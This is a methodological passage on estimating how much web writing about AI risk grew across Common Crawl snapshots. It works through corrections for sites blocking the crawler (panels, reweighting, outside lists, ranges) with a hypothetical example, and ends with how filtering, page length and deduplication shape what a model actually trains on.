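A panel controls for access but not for other changes in how the crawler works. If forum coverage fell from 50% to 40% because the crawler returned less often to old posts, the panel would show 8,000 forum captures in the second snapshot, an increase of 60%, even though the number of forum posts had doubled. Counting only captures of posts from the previous few months would reduce this error, because the crawler has had less time to start skipping them.

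To build the panel, the analyst has to check each site's archived robots.txt files, then look for server refusals, removal requests and changes of address. The analyst should drop a site whose owner closes it for six months and then reopens it, or its return will look like a burst of writing.

### Weighting each kind of site

Reweighting corrects the panel's mix. The analyst measures growth separately for each kind of site, then combines the results in proportion to each kind's size on the web. In the example, forums held 20% of the AI-risk pages at the start and news sites held 80%, so

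0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8

which is the true growth of 180%.

In practice nobody knows the true mix at the start. The analyst might use the mix in the first snapshot, where forums made up 17% of captures and news sites 83%. This gives 183%, and the error is too small to matter because the two kinds of site had similar coverage at the start. An analyst who took the weights from the second snapshot would badly undercount news.

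Reweighting can only correct for differences between the categories of site that the analyst defines. If all news sites form one category, a few tabloids and local papers that still allow Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, represent the national newspapers that now block it. Splitting the category helps until one part has almost no sites that allow CCBot. A separate category for the largest newspapers, for example, would depend on the few that still do.

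Small groups with low coverage also make errors larger. To estimate the number of pages online, the analyst multiplies each captured news page by 5 in the second snapshot, since coverage is 20%, but by only 1.67 in the first. If one open publisher put out a special series of 1,000 pages and the crawler captured 600 of them in the second snapshot, the estimate for the whole web would rise by 3,000.

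### Estimating coverage from an outside list

Another remedy is to measure coverage with a list of pages known to exist. The fraction of these pages found in the snapshot is an estimate of coverage. Dividing the number of captures by this fraction gives an estimate of the number of pages online.

LessWrong is the best case for measuring coverage because its archive lists every public post with its identifier. An analyst can match posts to Common Crawl captures one by one and calculate coverage for each year of posts. The estimate applies only to LessWrong, and an archive copied in 2026 is less complete for 2012 than for 2025.

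No comparable list exists for news. Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped build the website of *AI 2027*, says many hundreds of news stories in more than a dozen languages have featured the scenario, and it links to a sample of them. An analyst could look up their addresses to see how many the crawler captured. But the sample is hand-picked and probably favors prominent outlets, which are the most likely to block the crawler.

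The choice of list can change the answer completely. In the example, 200 news articles from a representative list of 1,000 would appear in the second snapshot, and the analyst would correctly estimate 24,000 / 0.2 = 120,000 news pages. The table shows the result with two unrepresentative lists, assuming the analyst knows the other numbers.

| List of 1,000 articles | Found in snapshot | Estimated news pages | Estimated growth in all AI-risk pages |
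|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly large newspapers | 100 | 240,000 | +420% |
| Representative | 200 | 120,000 | +180% |
| Mostly small open sites | 400 | 60,000 | +60% |

A list gathered by following links has a further problem, because Common Crawl finds pages the same way. Well-linked pages will be in both the list and the snapshot more often than obscure ones, so coverage will seem too high and the web too small. Paris and colleagues describe an early case, a 1998 estimate of the web's size based on the overlap between search engines. A later analysis of the same data allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, and its estimate was about 2.5 times higher.

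If a newspaper has closed its site to the crawler completely, its coverage in the snapshot is zero, and dividing by coverage cannot recover how much it published. The analyst needs a count from the publisher's own archive, like the one Shen made for the Journal.

Estimates of growth also depend on how coverage is defined. Paris and colleagues define it as the fraction of crawlable pages that a crawl captures, so a newspaper that blocks crawlers drops out of the calculation. By their definition, news coverage in the example's second snapshot is 60%, because the crawler took 24,000 of the 40,000 pages it could reach. That figure describes the crawler correctly, but an analyst who divided by it would conclude that news writing hadn't grown.

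### Setting limits on what is missing

When no good list exists, the analyst can calculate a range instead of a single figure. For the low end, the analyst assumes that the closed sites published nothing about AI risk after they closed, and for the high end, that they published as much about it as comparable open sites.

In the example, the 24,000 news captures in the second snapshot imply 40,000 pages on the open news sites. The forums have another 20,000. If the closed sites wrote nothing, the total is 60,000, which is 20% more than at the start. If they tripled their output as the open sites did, they have 80,000 pages, and the total is 140,000, which is 180% more than at the start.

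A range of 20% to 180% is too wide to be very useful. The low end is hard to believe, because it would mean that newspapers stopped writing about AI risk when they blocked a crawler. The Journal was probably blocking CCBot by the end of the year in which its share of AI-risk articles was highest. A more sensible low end would assume that the closed sites kept writing about AI risk at their old level. They had about 26,700 pages in the first snapshot, so the total would be about 86,700, an increase of 73%.

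Growth could also exceed the high end. If the closed newspapers increased their output fivefold while the open ones tripled theirs, the total would be about 193,000 pages and the growth 287%. An analyst should therefore call these figures scenarios and state the assumption behind each one about the missing sites.

The table compares every method on the same example, where the true growth is 180%.

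| Method | Estimated growth |
|---|---|
| Raw captures | 17% |
| Share of the snapshot | 68% |
| Fixed panel | 162% |
| Fixed panel, reweighted by kind of site | 180% |
| Closed sites wrote nothing | 20% |
| Closed sites stayed at their old level | 73% |
| Closed sites grew as fast as open ones | 180% |

Two of the methods give exactly 180% because the example assumes that open and closed sites grew equally fast. With real data, nobody could check this assumption from the snapshots alone. A reasonable approach would be to use LessWrong's own archive, a reweighted panel for news, and a range for the sites that closed, then see whether the conclusion holds across all of them.

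### What the web said and what a model read

Whether to correct for coverage depends on the purpose of the count. An analyst who wants to know how much people wrote about AI risk should correct for it, which gives 180% in the example. This correction applies only to the number of AI risk pages. To estimate their share of the web, the analyst would also need to correct the snapshot's total, because coverage of recipes, shops and sports pages changes too.

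An analyst who wants to know what text a language model was trained on shouldn't correct for changes in coverage. A newspaper article that the crawler never fetched can't influence a model through Common Crawl, however many people read it. For a model trained on the raw snapshots, the uncorrected 68% rise in the share and the shift towards forums correctly describe the training data.

Developers also filter a raw snapshot before training a model on it. Suppose a developer's filters keep 30% of the forum pages and 20% of the news pages, perhaps because many news pages are near-copies of the same agency story. In the second snapshot, 3,000 of the 10,000 forum pages and 4,800 of the 24,000 news pages would remain.

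Page length also matters because models learn from words. A LessWrong post with its comments averages about 3,400 words. If the example's forum pages are that long and its news articles average 600 words, forums make up a larger share of the AI-risk text at each step.

| | Forum share of AI-risk pages | Forum share of AI-risk words |
|---|---|---|
| On the web | 14% | 49% |
| In the snapshot | 29% | 70% |
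| After filtering | 38% | 78% |

Page length matters as much as coverage. In this example, forums already had almost half of the words on the web because their pages are so long. If the crawler captured posts without their comments, or a filter dropped the longest threads, forums' measured share of the words would be much lower.

An essay captured identically in 20 snapshots could appear 20 times in FineWeb but at most once in the data for Olmo 3, whose developers removed copies across snapshots. An analyst who wants to know what a particular model was trained on should therefore use its final corpus, if the developer has published it. The count should include repeats and account for the proportions in which the developer mixed sources.

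Some publishers that closed their sites to crawlers have sold licences to AI companies, so a company's training data may include newspaper articles on AI risk that are missing from the Common Crawl snapshots. The snapshots can't show how many, and companies rarely publish lists of what they trained on.
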